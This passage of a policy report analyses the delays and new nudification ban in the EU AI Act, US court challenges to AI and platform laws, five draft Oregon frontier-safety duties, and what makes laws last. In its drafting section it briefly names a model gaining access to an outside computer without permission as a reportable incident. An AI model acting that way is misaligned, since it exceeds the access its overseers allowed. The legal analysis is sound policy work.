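The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement had begun on August 2, 2026, along with the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect by giving the Commission's AI Office sole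 authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI within the largest platforms and search engines.

### The ban on nudification tools

The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification. The Parliament asked for one after users made sexualized images of real people with Grok, and the final agreement included it, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

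A supplier breaks the ban by selling a tool intended for making such material, or by selling a general tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces it, without reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. If an image generator refuses requests to undress people but users find a wording that gets past the filter, the company has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to respond once it learns of the problem. A user is liable only for making the material on purpose. Suppliers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

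The EU ban is narrower than Minnesota's because it allows images made with consent and pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. It lists the intimate parts it covers and leaves out cartoons, medical images and virtual fitting rooms that expose none of those parts. Its preamble justifies the ban as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and stresses that suppliers of general tools need only take reasonable precautions. xAI's complaint that Minnesota punishes even careful companies would be much weaker against the EU rule.

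### Who wanted the delay and who opposed it

According to Niestadt's briefing, most business groups wanted more time, though for different reasons. SMEunited, which represents small firms, said its members could not comply without standards and official guidance, and wanted the start dates tied to them. The telecommunications groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA's European arm preferred fixed dates and named the two that later became law. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, also welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

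Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any reopening of the Act because they feared a rollback of fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organization, objected to the delay, the weaker literacy duty and the loss of registration. The EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's general aim but opposed the changes to literacy and registration. European doctors raised similar objections to both changes.

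Opponents had the most success on registration and literacy, where lawmakers restored part of what the Commission wanted to remove, but they got almost nothing on the delay. Supporters of the delay may have had to make concessions, because the high-risk duties would have started without a deal by August 2.

### Lobbying, missing standards or competition

The lack of standards best explains the delay itself. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines before the Commission made its proposal, and most of the standards still did not exist a year later. The postponement covered only the duties that depended on the standards. Small firms that did not want to weaken the Act would still have had good reason to ask for more time.

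Late standards do not explain the rest of the package. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025 and needed no technical standard. The Commission estimated that replacing it would have saved businesses €222.75 million, compared with €68 million to €204 million for the delay. The Commission had also announced a drive to simplify EU law in February 2025, two months before the first standards deadline passed. The drive drew on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that heavy regulation could leave European companies less competitive than those in "other blocs". After the May agreement, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) again presented the Omnibus as a way to boost competitiveness. American companies are the obvious rivals in AI, so competition with the United States was probably part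 of the motive, but these documents do not establish that the US government applied pressure.

Lobbying affected the details more clearly than the decision to delay. In March 2026 business organizations asked for AI in already regulated products to come under each sector's own laws, but they won this only for machinery. CCIA also wanted existing systems to have twelve months to start marking AI-made content, six more than the Commission had proposed, but the final law gave them four. These results suggest that industry did not simply dictate the outcome.

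The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical, and this made the trade-offs harder to judge. "Technical" is a reasonable description of a new date, but not of removing a duty from every company that supplies or uses AI.

### When a duty depends on a later document

The 2024 Act set a fixed date for duties but left others to write the details, and it had no provision for moving the date if those details were late. Legislators therefore had to choose between letting the duties take effect with general wording that companies found hard to apply and passing a new law to postpone them.

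The Commission's plan would have solved this by starting the countdown to the duties only when the compliance aids were ready. The risk is that whoever controls the standards also controls when the duties begin. Industry experts help write the standards, and companies that would rather not comply could benefit from slow drafting. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The plan would have limited the risk by setting final dates for the duties to start, even without standards.

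Giving up the trigger probably made little difference. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, the standard on logging, lists publication for May 30, 2027. Six months after that is November 30, two days before the fixed date. The Commission could have started the six-month period earlier by relying on other aids, but its guidance was late as well.

The fixed dates leave the EU open to the same problem. If the logging standard needs three months between adoption and citation, as the quality management standard did, companies will have about three months to apply it before December 2, 2027. Further delays would give them a good argument for another postponement. The new law requires the Commission to have compliance aids ready in time but sets no automatic consequence if it doesn't.

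Legislators can reduce this dependence by arranging a substitute document. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are not ready, but those were late too. For general-purpose models, the Commission had still not requested any standards by October 2026. It relied instead on a code of practice, which outside experts finished in July 2025, weeks before the duties began. The code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but the duties started on time. The comparison isn't perfect, because it is much easier to write for a few dozen model developers than for thousands of companies selling everything from exam software to medical devices.

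The nudification ban needed no separate document. Its requirement of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is fairly open-ended, but the law's preamble gives examples, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse. Legislators were willing to apply the ban a little over four months after the law entered into force.

### Parts on separate timetables

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the rules on general-purpose models had applied for more than three months. Postponing them would have suspended duties that developers were already supposed to meet. The high-risk duties had not started, so postponing them removed no existing protection. Colorado's 2024 Act had one main start date, so each delay postponed all of its duties together.

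Taking effect early does not fully protect a rule, since the literacy duty was already in force and was still greatly weakened. But that duty was vague, the Commission considered it costly for small firms, and few people would have noticed its absence. The bans in force since February 2025 were kept, and more were added.

Setting separate dates for different duties probably also made the delay easier to pass. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, could defend the deal as extending some timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", as the European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes him. Suspending the whole Act would have been much harder to defend. The EU had scheduled the most demanding duties last to give companies time to prepare, which also made those duties the easiest to postpone.

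## Writing a safety duty that holds up in court

Companies and trade groups have challenged enough US laws on AI and online platforms to give drafters some guidance. The table lists the main provisions as they stood in early December 2026.

| Provision | Type of duty | Legal ground | Test | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York price labels | Disclosure: one factual sentence | Compelled speech | *Zauderer* | Upheld | Trial court ruling, October 2025; appealed |
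| California emissions, Scopes 1 and 2 | Disclosure: own past emissions | Compelled speech | Intermediate | In force | Preliminary, November 2026 |
| California training-data summaries | Disclosure: facts about a product | Compelled speech, taking, vagueness | Intermediate | In force | Preliminary, March 2026; appeal argued in November |
| California emissions, Scope 3 | Disclosure: other people's emissions | Compelled speech | Strict | Likely invalid | Preliminary, November 2026 |
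| California climate-risk reports | Disclosure: forecasts and judgments | Compelled speech | Strict | Likely invalid | Preliminary, November 2026 |
| California hate-speech reports | Disclosure: opinions | Compelled speech | Strict | State agreed not to enforce | Settled, February 2025 |
| California design code, risk reports | Disclosure: opinions | Compelled speech | Strict | Blocked | Preliminary, August 2024 |
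| Colorado social media warnings | Disclosure: message chosen by the state | Compelled speech | Strict | Blocked | Preliminary, November 2025 |
| California private-mode default for minors | Conduct: one design setting | First Amendment | Intermediate | In force | Preliminary, September 2025 |
| Texas app store law | Conduct: age checks and consent, plus age ratings | First Amendment, vagueness | Intermediate at most | In force | Injunction stayed, June 2026; appeal pending |
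| California design code, limits on children's data | Conduct: avoid loosely defined harm | Vagueness | Clarity of the text | Blocked | Preliminary, March 2026 |
| Arkansas ban on addictive practices | Conduct: avoid causing an effect | Vagueness | Clarity of the text | Blocked for NetChoice's members | Preliminary, April 2026 |
| California deepfake removal duty | Conduct: remove or label posts | Section 230 | Preemption | Blocked | Final trial court judgment, August 2025; appealed |
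| Minnesota nudification ban | Conduct: withhold a tool | First Amendment | Undecided | On hold, at least for xAI | Injunction during appeal, October 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Conduct: reasonable care, plus disclosure | Speech, vagueness, commerce, equal protection | Undecided | Replaced | Lawsuit paused, April 2026 |
| California election deepfake ban | Ban on speech | First Amendment, vagueness | Strict | Struck down | Final trial court ruling, August 2025 |
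| Minnesota election deepfake ban | Ban on speech | First Amendment | Undecided | In force | Injunction denied; upheld February 2026 |

The three disclosure duties still in force require companies to disclose facts about their own products or operations, while the five that failed required opinions, forecasts, other people's data or a message that the state chose. Fewer duties regulate conduct, and for those, clarity seems to matter most. Judges have let states require a specific setting or check but have blocked rules against causing a loosely defined harm.

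These patterns come from a small and uneven sample. Companies choose which laws to challenge, and more than half of the provisions are from California. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, will not rule on warnings soon, because Colorado's attorney general dropped the state's appeal over its social media notices on December 2, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the law.

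### When a rule on conduct is also a rule on speech

Courts review disclosure laws under the First Amendment, but they may not apply that review to a rule on conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to use a public health law to close an adult bookstore because people used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, even though closing the shop would also stop it selling books, because the law applied to any building used for prostitution.

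David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Under the *O'Brien* test, a government may restrict conduct that carries a message if it has the power to act, the rule furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule limits speech no more than that interest requires. In O'Brien's case, the government wanted men to keep their draft cards whatever they thought of the war.

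A state cannot qualify for this easier test just by describing its law as a rule on conduct. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in drug marketing, and barred drug companies from using the records that way. The state argued that it was regulating a commodity, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), partly because researchers could still buy the data that marketers could not.

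The Ninth Circuit applied a similar idea on October 29, 2026, to a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. California argued that the law didn't involve speech. Judge Richard Tallman (2026), in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, wrote that a punishment was illegal only if the employer had communicated certain messages at the meeting. Under the law, a restaurant could fire a waiter for skipping food safety training but not for skipping a talk on a ballot measure. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and upheld a preliminary injunction against the law.

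A drafter can ask whether an inspector could tell that a company broke a proposed rule without reading what anyone said. An inspector can enforce a duty to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft by checking locks and passwords, but has to read conversations to enforce a ban on models that spread extremism. A duty to keep models from helping people make biological weapons is in between, because its purpose is to prevent deaths, but the inspector has to read the model's answers to test the safeguards.

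The First Amendment does not protect all dangerous instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for such instructions does not intend to help criminals.

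### Is the output of an AI model speech?

As of July 2026, courts had not definitively settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son used it heavily and then killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

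On May 21, 2025, Conway declined to dismiss the case, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

Conway left open whether the outputs are protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the suit, overstates the ruling when it says the court held that they are not. Conway also decided not to send the question to an appeals court immediately, as EFF notes. The parties settled, so the case will not produce an appeals ruling.

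Later lawsuits have not filled the gap. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI proceed, but the issue was whether it overlapped too much with state court cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). In October, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was still arguing that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

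Opponents of First Amendment protection for AI output say that a language model strings words together by probability and does not intend to communicate anything. Justice Barrett expressed a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves content moderation to an AI tool.

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues for protection on the grounds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide which requests a model will refuse, and that users have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign political propaganda only to people who asked for it. Barthold also rejects the claim that a chatbot is merely a product, since books and films are products too.

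The argument about users is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can mean anything. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues, though, that the First Amendment may protect some algorithmic speech without covering every AI output. EFF supports protection but accepts rules that are properly tailored to a harm. Drafters should therefore assume that a court will treat a model's answers as speech, and focus the law mainly on testing, security and reporting.

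States could also regulate the model itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which people can read, but not its weights. It compares software to a building, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and builders but whose functional features get no protection. If courts accept this, a rule on securing weights would be quite safe from a First Amendment challenge. Requiring developers to get a license before release is riskier, because a court might treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which judges rarely allow.

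### Five drafts of one duty

Suppose Oregon legislators want to make it less likely that someone uses a frontier model to build a weapon that kills thousands of people. Their lawyers write five alternative bills, all covering large developers that offer a frontier model to Oregonians:

- **Reasonable care:** the developer must take reasonable care to prevent such misuse, and the attorney general can sue before anyone is hurt.
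- **Risk assessment:** with each new model, the developer must publish its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe over the next two years and say whether that risk is acceptable.
- **Own protocol:** the developer must publish the safety protocol it uses and follow it.
- **Incident reports:** within five days of discovering any of several listed events, the developer must send a state agency the date and the facts. The agency keeps the report confidential.
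- **State warning:** the developer must begin every conversation with the sentence "This AI could help someone commit mass murder."

The table ranks the drafts by how likely they seem to survive in court under current law. The last column shows how the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill to override state safety laws, would affect each draft.

| Rank | Draft | Compelled speech risk | Vagueness risk | Commerce Clause risk | Under the FRONTIER Act |
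|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident reports | Fairly low | Low | Low | Displaced |
| 2 | Own protocol | Moderate for publishing, low for following | Low | Low | Duty to publish displaced |
| 3 | Reasonable care | None, but developers may claim that outputs are speech | Moderate | Moderate | Probably spared |
| 4 | Risk assessment | High | Moderate | Low | Displaced |
| 5 | State warning | Very high | Low | Low | Uncertain |

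A good precedent for requiring incident reports is Oregon's HB 4005, which requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency when they raise a drug's price beyond a threshold. Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, reversed a ruling for the industry's trade group, PhRMA, though one of the three judges dissented in part. According to Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the court held that the reports are not unconstitutional compelled speech, and that the law is not a taking on its face just because the state might later publish trade secrets.

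In a petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) objected that manufacturers must write "narrative justifications" for their prices, and that the agency must publish even confidential information if it thinks this is in the public interest. The incident-report draft avoids both problems, because the developer would not have to justify anything and the agency would keep the report confidential.

The draft's weakness is its connection to commerce, because a hacker stealing a model is not clearly about a sale the way a price increase is. California's hate-speech reports also went to the attorney general, and the requirement to file them still lost in court, so a state cannot assume that sending reports only to officials makes the requirement legally safe.

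Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the Ninth Circuit, in that hate-speech case, suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their "existing" moderation policies. This supports the own-protocol draft, so Oregon should ask for whatever protocol the developer already uses instead of listing topics that it must discuss. Vagueness is also a smaller problem because the developer writes the standard it has to meet.

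The risk assessment combines a forecast with a value judgment, as California's climate-risk reports did. Oregon could improve it by no longer asking whether the risk is acceptable and requesting only the results of tests the developer has already run.

The state warning would have slightly better prospects than Colorado's notices. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that Judge Martínez ruled against Colorado partly because platforms had "no economic motivation" to convey its message, whereas a chatbot subscription is at least a product for sale. Eighteen attorneys general had defended the notices as "fact-based" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026)), but the Oregon sentence predicts something that experts dispute. The state would also have to show that the warning prevents misuse, and it might instead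 attract a would-be murderer to the chatbot.

NetChoice sued in April 2026 over a Minnesota law requiring mental health warnings for all social media users (Grande, 2026, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*). The case could be a second test of warnings written by states.

### Should reasonable care rank first?

A lawyer who handles injury cases might rank a duty of reasonable care first. Negligence law has applied to manufacturers for more than a century, and the draft duty compels no speech. The judges in the climate case named direct limits on emissions as a less restrictive option than required reports. The ranking also relies on cases that are mostly about speech, and the Colorado suit was paused before any judge had ruled on a statutory duty of care for AI.

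This objection is persuasive for a duty that applies only after someone is hurt. Courts would probably treat such a law as ordinary negligence, and it would deserve first place. The Oregon draft is harder to defend because the attorney general can sue before any harm occurs. A jury in a negligence case knows what went wrong and can ask whether a sensible company would have prevented it. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the state has to persuade a judge that 200 safety tests were too few, even though experts don't agree much on how many are enough.

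A case about misuse would also focus on what the model told the user, so the developer could raise the question that Conway left open in *Garcia*. Section 230 would probably help the developer less, since the answers come from the model and not from a third party. The developer could also argue under the Commerce Clause that it cannot train a separate model for Oregon. These risks are only moderate, and the reasonable-care draft could easily swap ranks with the own-protocol draft. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the reasonable-care draft would fare much better than the two drafts ranked above it.

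### What drafting can fix

Consider a bad first version of the incident-report bill: "Developers must report serious safety problems. The penalty is $10,000 per user affected."

The most useful change is to define a reportable event by facts. The bill could list the theft of a model's weights, a model gaining access to an outside computer without permission, and a safeguard failing for more than 24 hours. Engineers can check their records for these events, but they could honestly disagree about what counts as "serious". Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to AI products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Factual definitions mainly help against vagueness and compelled-speech claims, but the list may miss new kinds of failure.

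Legislators also need evidence for their findings. California's studies helped save its rule requiring Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports, while its greenwashing argument failed for lack of proof. Oregon could collect documented cases where a developer learned of an attack late or told nobody, and compare what different developers report voluntarily. This evidence would help under intermediate scrutiny and would be essential under strict scrutiny, since a challenger will say that voluntary reporting works well enough.

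The legislative history should match the bill's stated purpose. In the climate case, the challengers devoted part of their opening brief to the claim that legislators openly wanted "to shame and pressure corporations", as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it in a heading. xAI made a similar argument against the training-data law, but its quotation came from a supporter of the bill. The state can quote a sponsor who says that incident reports will help hospitals prepare for attacks, but a sponsor who promises to teach Silicon Valley a lesson helps the challenger. Even a careful record can't save a law whose text discriminates by viewpoint.

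A severability clause works best if each part of the law makes sense alone. The risk reports and the 90-day period for fixing violations in California's design code did not, and judges blocked them together. If Oregon combined several of the drafts, each duty should have its own definitions, deadline and penalty.

An in-state trigger, such as offering the model to Oregon residents, protects against the Commerce Clause claim that Oregon is regulating business elsewhere. But a bill with this trigger does not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only inside its own offices in another state.

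The penalty of $10,000 per user makes the law easier for the developer's lawyers to attack, because one late report could cost $10 billion if a million people had used the model. xAI used a similar calculation against Minnesota's nudification ban. A cap of, say, $5 million per unreported incident would make the law look more reasonable and give companies less reason to sue. It would not fix problems of vagueness or compelled speech, and a very rich company may choose to pay the fine.

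Exemptions need the most care because a law can be weakened both by the ones it includes and by the ones it leaves out. In *Sorrell*, Vermont's exemption for researchers made its restriction on marketers look like discrimination against a disfavored speaker. Colorado's diversity exemption gave xAI its clearest constitutional argument. But a law with too few exemptions can look overbroad, as xAI argues about Minnesota's nudification ban. Exemptions based on a company's size, or on a type of conduct such as testing in a sealed laboratory, are safer than ones based on a message or a cause. Oregon, for example, could exempt small developers without giving a judge much reason to suspect its motives.

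### The safest draft may protect people least

Of the five drafts, the one requiring incident reports is the most likely to hold up in court, but developers file those reports only after something has gone wrong. If the first serious misuse of a model kills thousands of people, a report five days later will not help them. The draft requiring a company to follow its own safety protocol applies earlier, but the company can comply by writing a weak protocol. Only the reasonable-care draft lets the state object to poor safeguards before anyone is hurt.

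A law can therefore be worth passing even if it is more likely than another to lose in court. Suppose, for illustration, that incident reports have a 90% chance of surviving in court and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2%, while a duty of care has a 40% chance and would cut it by 10%. The expected reduction is 1.8% for the reports (0.9 × 2) and 4% for the duty of care (0.4 × 10). A legislature that chose the reports over the duty of care would give up more than half of the expected benefit.

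This calculation leaves out the harm that losing in court can do. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend, and the damage could spread to other states. That risk is a good reason to avoid the state warning, which would probably be struck down and would do little good if upheld. It is a weaker reason to avoid a duty of care, because a ruling that the duty is too vague would mostly concern Oregon's wording.

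Oregon could require incident reports and impose a duty of care in separate parts of one law, so that a judge could block the duty and leave the reporting requirement in place. If the effects of the two parts simply added up, the expected reduction would be 5.8%.

Oregon could also replace some of the general duty of care with specific conduct duties. It could require developers to encrypt model weights, test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and keep the ability to cut off a user's access. These duties would do more to prevent a disaster than reports would, and they are much clearer than "reasonable care". But specific rules become outdated quickly. An agency could update them, but developers would then depend on the agency to do so on time, as European companies depended on technical standards that arrived late.

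Incident reports could make these stronger duties easier to defend later. After two years, Oregon might have records of 30 incidents, including several that a particular safeguard would have prevented. If a judge asked whether that safeguard was necessary, the state could cite those incidents as evidence.

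## Writing a law that outlasts a change of government

A legislature can repeal a duty that courts have upheld, and it doesn't need a constitutional reason. Political scientists have studied which laws last, though mostly by looking at the US Congress.

### What research finds about repeal and amendment

Federal programs end or change more often than their reputation suggests, especially when they are new. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programs would end or change substantially within a decade. Programs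 that survive their first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

Repeals of major laws are rarer. Working from old newspapers and reference books, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans had in 1995. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that, in their statistical model, one standard deviation more unity roughly tripled the chance of a repeal that year (a 208% increase). Patashnik says the two researchers found in a later book that laws passed by one party alone face a higher risk of repeal than laws passed with votes from both.

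Research on amendments seems to point the other way. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that Congress amends major laws sooner if a diverse coalition wrote them. According to a project summary on Grantome, a website about research grants, laws also last longer if they pass under unified government, are less divisive or are less complex.

The two sets of findings are compatible if writing a law and voting for it have different effects. When several factions write a bill together, it contains compromises that some of them will later want to undo. A bill that one coalition writes and the other party also votes for avoids those compromises, and gives the other party less reason to repeal it. Illinois's frontier AI law is an example of the second kind, since Democrats control the state's government and almost every legislator supported the bill.

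How a law is passed also seems to affect how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation at the University of Texas, traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable ones usually went through long deliberation and several committees, and came to a vote before the last moments of a session. Colorado rushed both its 2024 AI Act and the replacement through at the end of a session, so by this measure the new law is no more likely to last.

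These are all correlations. Legislators may deliberate calmly about a subject because it is uncontroversial, and the law may last for the same reason.

Patashnik's research on what happens after a law passes shows that reforms last if they create groups with a stake in them, lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken the opposition. Airline deregulation did all of this. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and new airlines grew up that depended on the open market. Opponents can also undermine a reform without repealing it, through new policies that defeat its purpose. Kelman (2008) describes this method, which Patashnik calls smothering, in *How to sustain reforms*.

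### Do the findings apply to state AI laws?

Research on how long federal programs last probably makes AI laws look safer from repeal than they are. Many federal programs pay people, who then defend them. A frontier safety law imposes costs on a few wealthy companies and spreads its benefits across millions of people who may never notice them. Patashnik names this combination as a warning sign.

Repealing a law usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate but only a simple majority in most state legislatures. However, one party controls the governorship and both chambers in most states, often for many years, so it may be a long time before opponents of a law win a majority. A law's supporters can also weaken it, as when Colorado rewrote its AI Act under the governor who had signed it.

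The best evidence on states is more encouraging. *How long do policy changes matter*, by Freitas-Groff, describes a study of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. The two groups are comparable because chance plays a large part in very close votes. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, which had passed later. Smaller datasets on state legislation showed a similar pattern.

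Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Policies persisted less if they affected more people, drew more news coverage, or were easier to bargain over, as taxes are. AI laws attract a lot of attention and contain many numbers to bargain over, so they will probably persist less than the average policy in the study.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in a single order that canceled dozens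 of Biden's actions.

Executive orders are the easiest rules to undo because a president can revoke them with a signature. An agency that wants to withdraw a finished regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Both chambers of Congress must pass a bill to repeal a statute. The Commerce Department proposed an AI reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. Finishing it might not have saved it, because Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majority under a special procedure.

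Even so, most executive orders survive. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, studied nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial ones. Many orders survive because nobody cares about them, and presidents have revoked some only because they were obsolete, as when President Reagan canceled more than 360 at once in 1986.

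An order's political context and contents also affect how likely it is to be revoked. The average chance of revocation in the next presidential term was 11%, and it rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015, President Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the government had scrapped much of the equipment, and Michigan's National Guard had blown up some of its vehicles in target practice.

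Biden's order was vulnerable on both counts, because the next president came from the other party and the reporting duty depended on officials continuing to enforce it. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that a president's orders can last if they strengthen interest groups that then defend the policy, but no large group benefited directly from the reports. By contrast, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up around the same time to test models, had staff and working relationships with developers, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 instead of closing it.

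### Time between passage and effect

Companies need time to comply with a new law, but opponents can use that time to lobby against it. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, included a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler (2024) calls such lost provisions the Act's "ghosts" and attributes them partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that help a law pass but make it easier to undo. A late start date is a good example, because a bill is easier to vote for when nobody has to pay yet.

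A law is also more likely to be repealed if people feel its costs before its benefits. A 1988 law expanded Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, but required them to pay more right away for benefits that came later. Their protests led to its repeal, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. AI safety laws nearly always have this problem, since a developer pays for an audit this year and the benefit may be that a disaster never happens.

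A long delay may not even improve compliance. According to the Grantome summary, people who expect a law to change will avoid investing in following it. An employer in Colorado in 2025 who heard the governor call for a new law had good reason to wait.

Legislators could count the sessions before a law takes effect, rather than the months. Colorado's legislature, which meets from January to May, postponed the state's AI Act to the end of June 2026. This left another whole session before the start date, and the legislature used it to replace the Act. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, before the legislature had met again. The short deadline worked because large developers already had safety frameworks. A small company that sells hiring software would need longer, but it could start sending simple notices early and have a year for the harder duties.

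### Votes from both parties

Minnesota passed each of its two laws on AI-made images by a combined House and Senate vote of 197 to 1. The 2023 law on deepfakes passed the House 131 to 0 and the Senate 66 to 1, according to LegiScan's *MN HF1370* (2023). The 2026 ban on nudification tools passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to Financial Radars' *This State Is Trying to Ban AI 'Nudification'*. Representative Drew Roach, who cast the only vote against the 2026 ban, argued that it did not address the root causes of the problem.

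This support did not protect either law from a lawsuit. The nudification ban is on hold, at least for xAI. The election part of the 2023 law has survived so far because its challengers lacked standing or waited too long to challenge it, not because a court found it constitutional.

Judges do not consider how many legislators voted for a law when they decide whether it violates the First Amendment, which exists partly to protect speech that most people dislike. The size of the majority matters little even when they weigh the harms of an injunction. In its brief against xAI, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office stressed that elected representatives had adopted the ban, but that would be equally true of a law that passed by one vote.

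Votes from both parties are still worth having because they make repeal less likely, but sponsors may have to drop the strongest duties to get them. A law that requires very little may last simply because nobody objects to it.

### Duties that companies already meet

A company that has already paid for compliance, as most large frontier developers had before SB 53, gains little from a repeal and may prefer that its competitors face the same costs. In 2019, when the first Trump administration was weakening emissions standards for cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to follow stricter ones. But General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court, although they had also been building cars to the existing standards. Past investment gives companies a reason to support a law, but other interests can outweigh it.

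A law based on existing practice changes less, which is the main objection to it, but it can still stop companies from lowering their standards under competitive pressure. Legislators could also raise the requirements later, as Illinois did by adding audits to the model it borrowed from California and New York.

### Agencies and rulemaking

A funded agency gives a law permanent staff who enforce it and collect evidence that it works. New York's RAISE Act creates an office for this, while SB 53 does not. But a hostile government can cut the office's budget without changing the statute. Stuart Kasdin found that programs funded through entitlements or the tax code survive better than those that depend on annual spending decisions, as most regulators do.

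Voters can give an agency more protection than legislators can. In 2020 Californians created a privacy agency by ballot measure, guaranteed it $10 million a year, and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. But ballot measures are expensive, and their mistakes are harder to fix.

The power to write rules lets an agency correct vague wording and add detail without a new statute, but it also lets the next administration loosen the rules without a vote. Colorado's attorney general, for instance, is writing rules for a law that his successor will enforce, and the successor could rewrite those rules. Legislators can limit this risk by setting minimum requirements in the statute. If the law requires incident reports within 15 days, it could let the agency shorten the deadline but not extend it.

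### Review and sunset clauses

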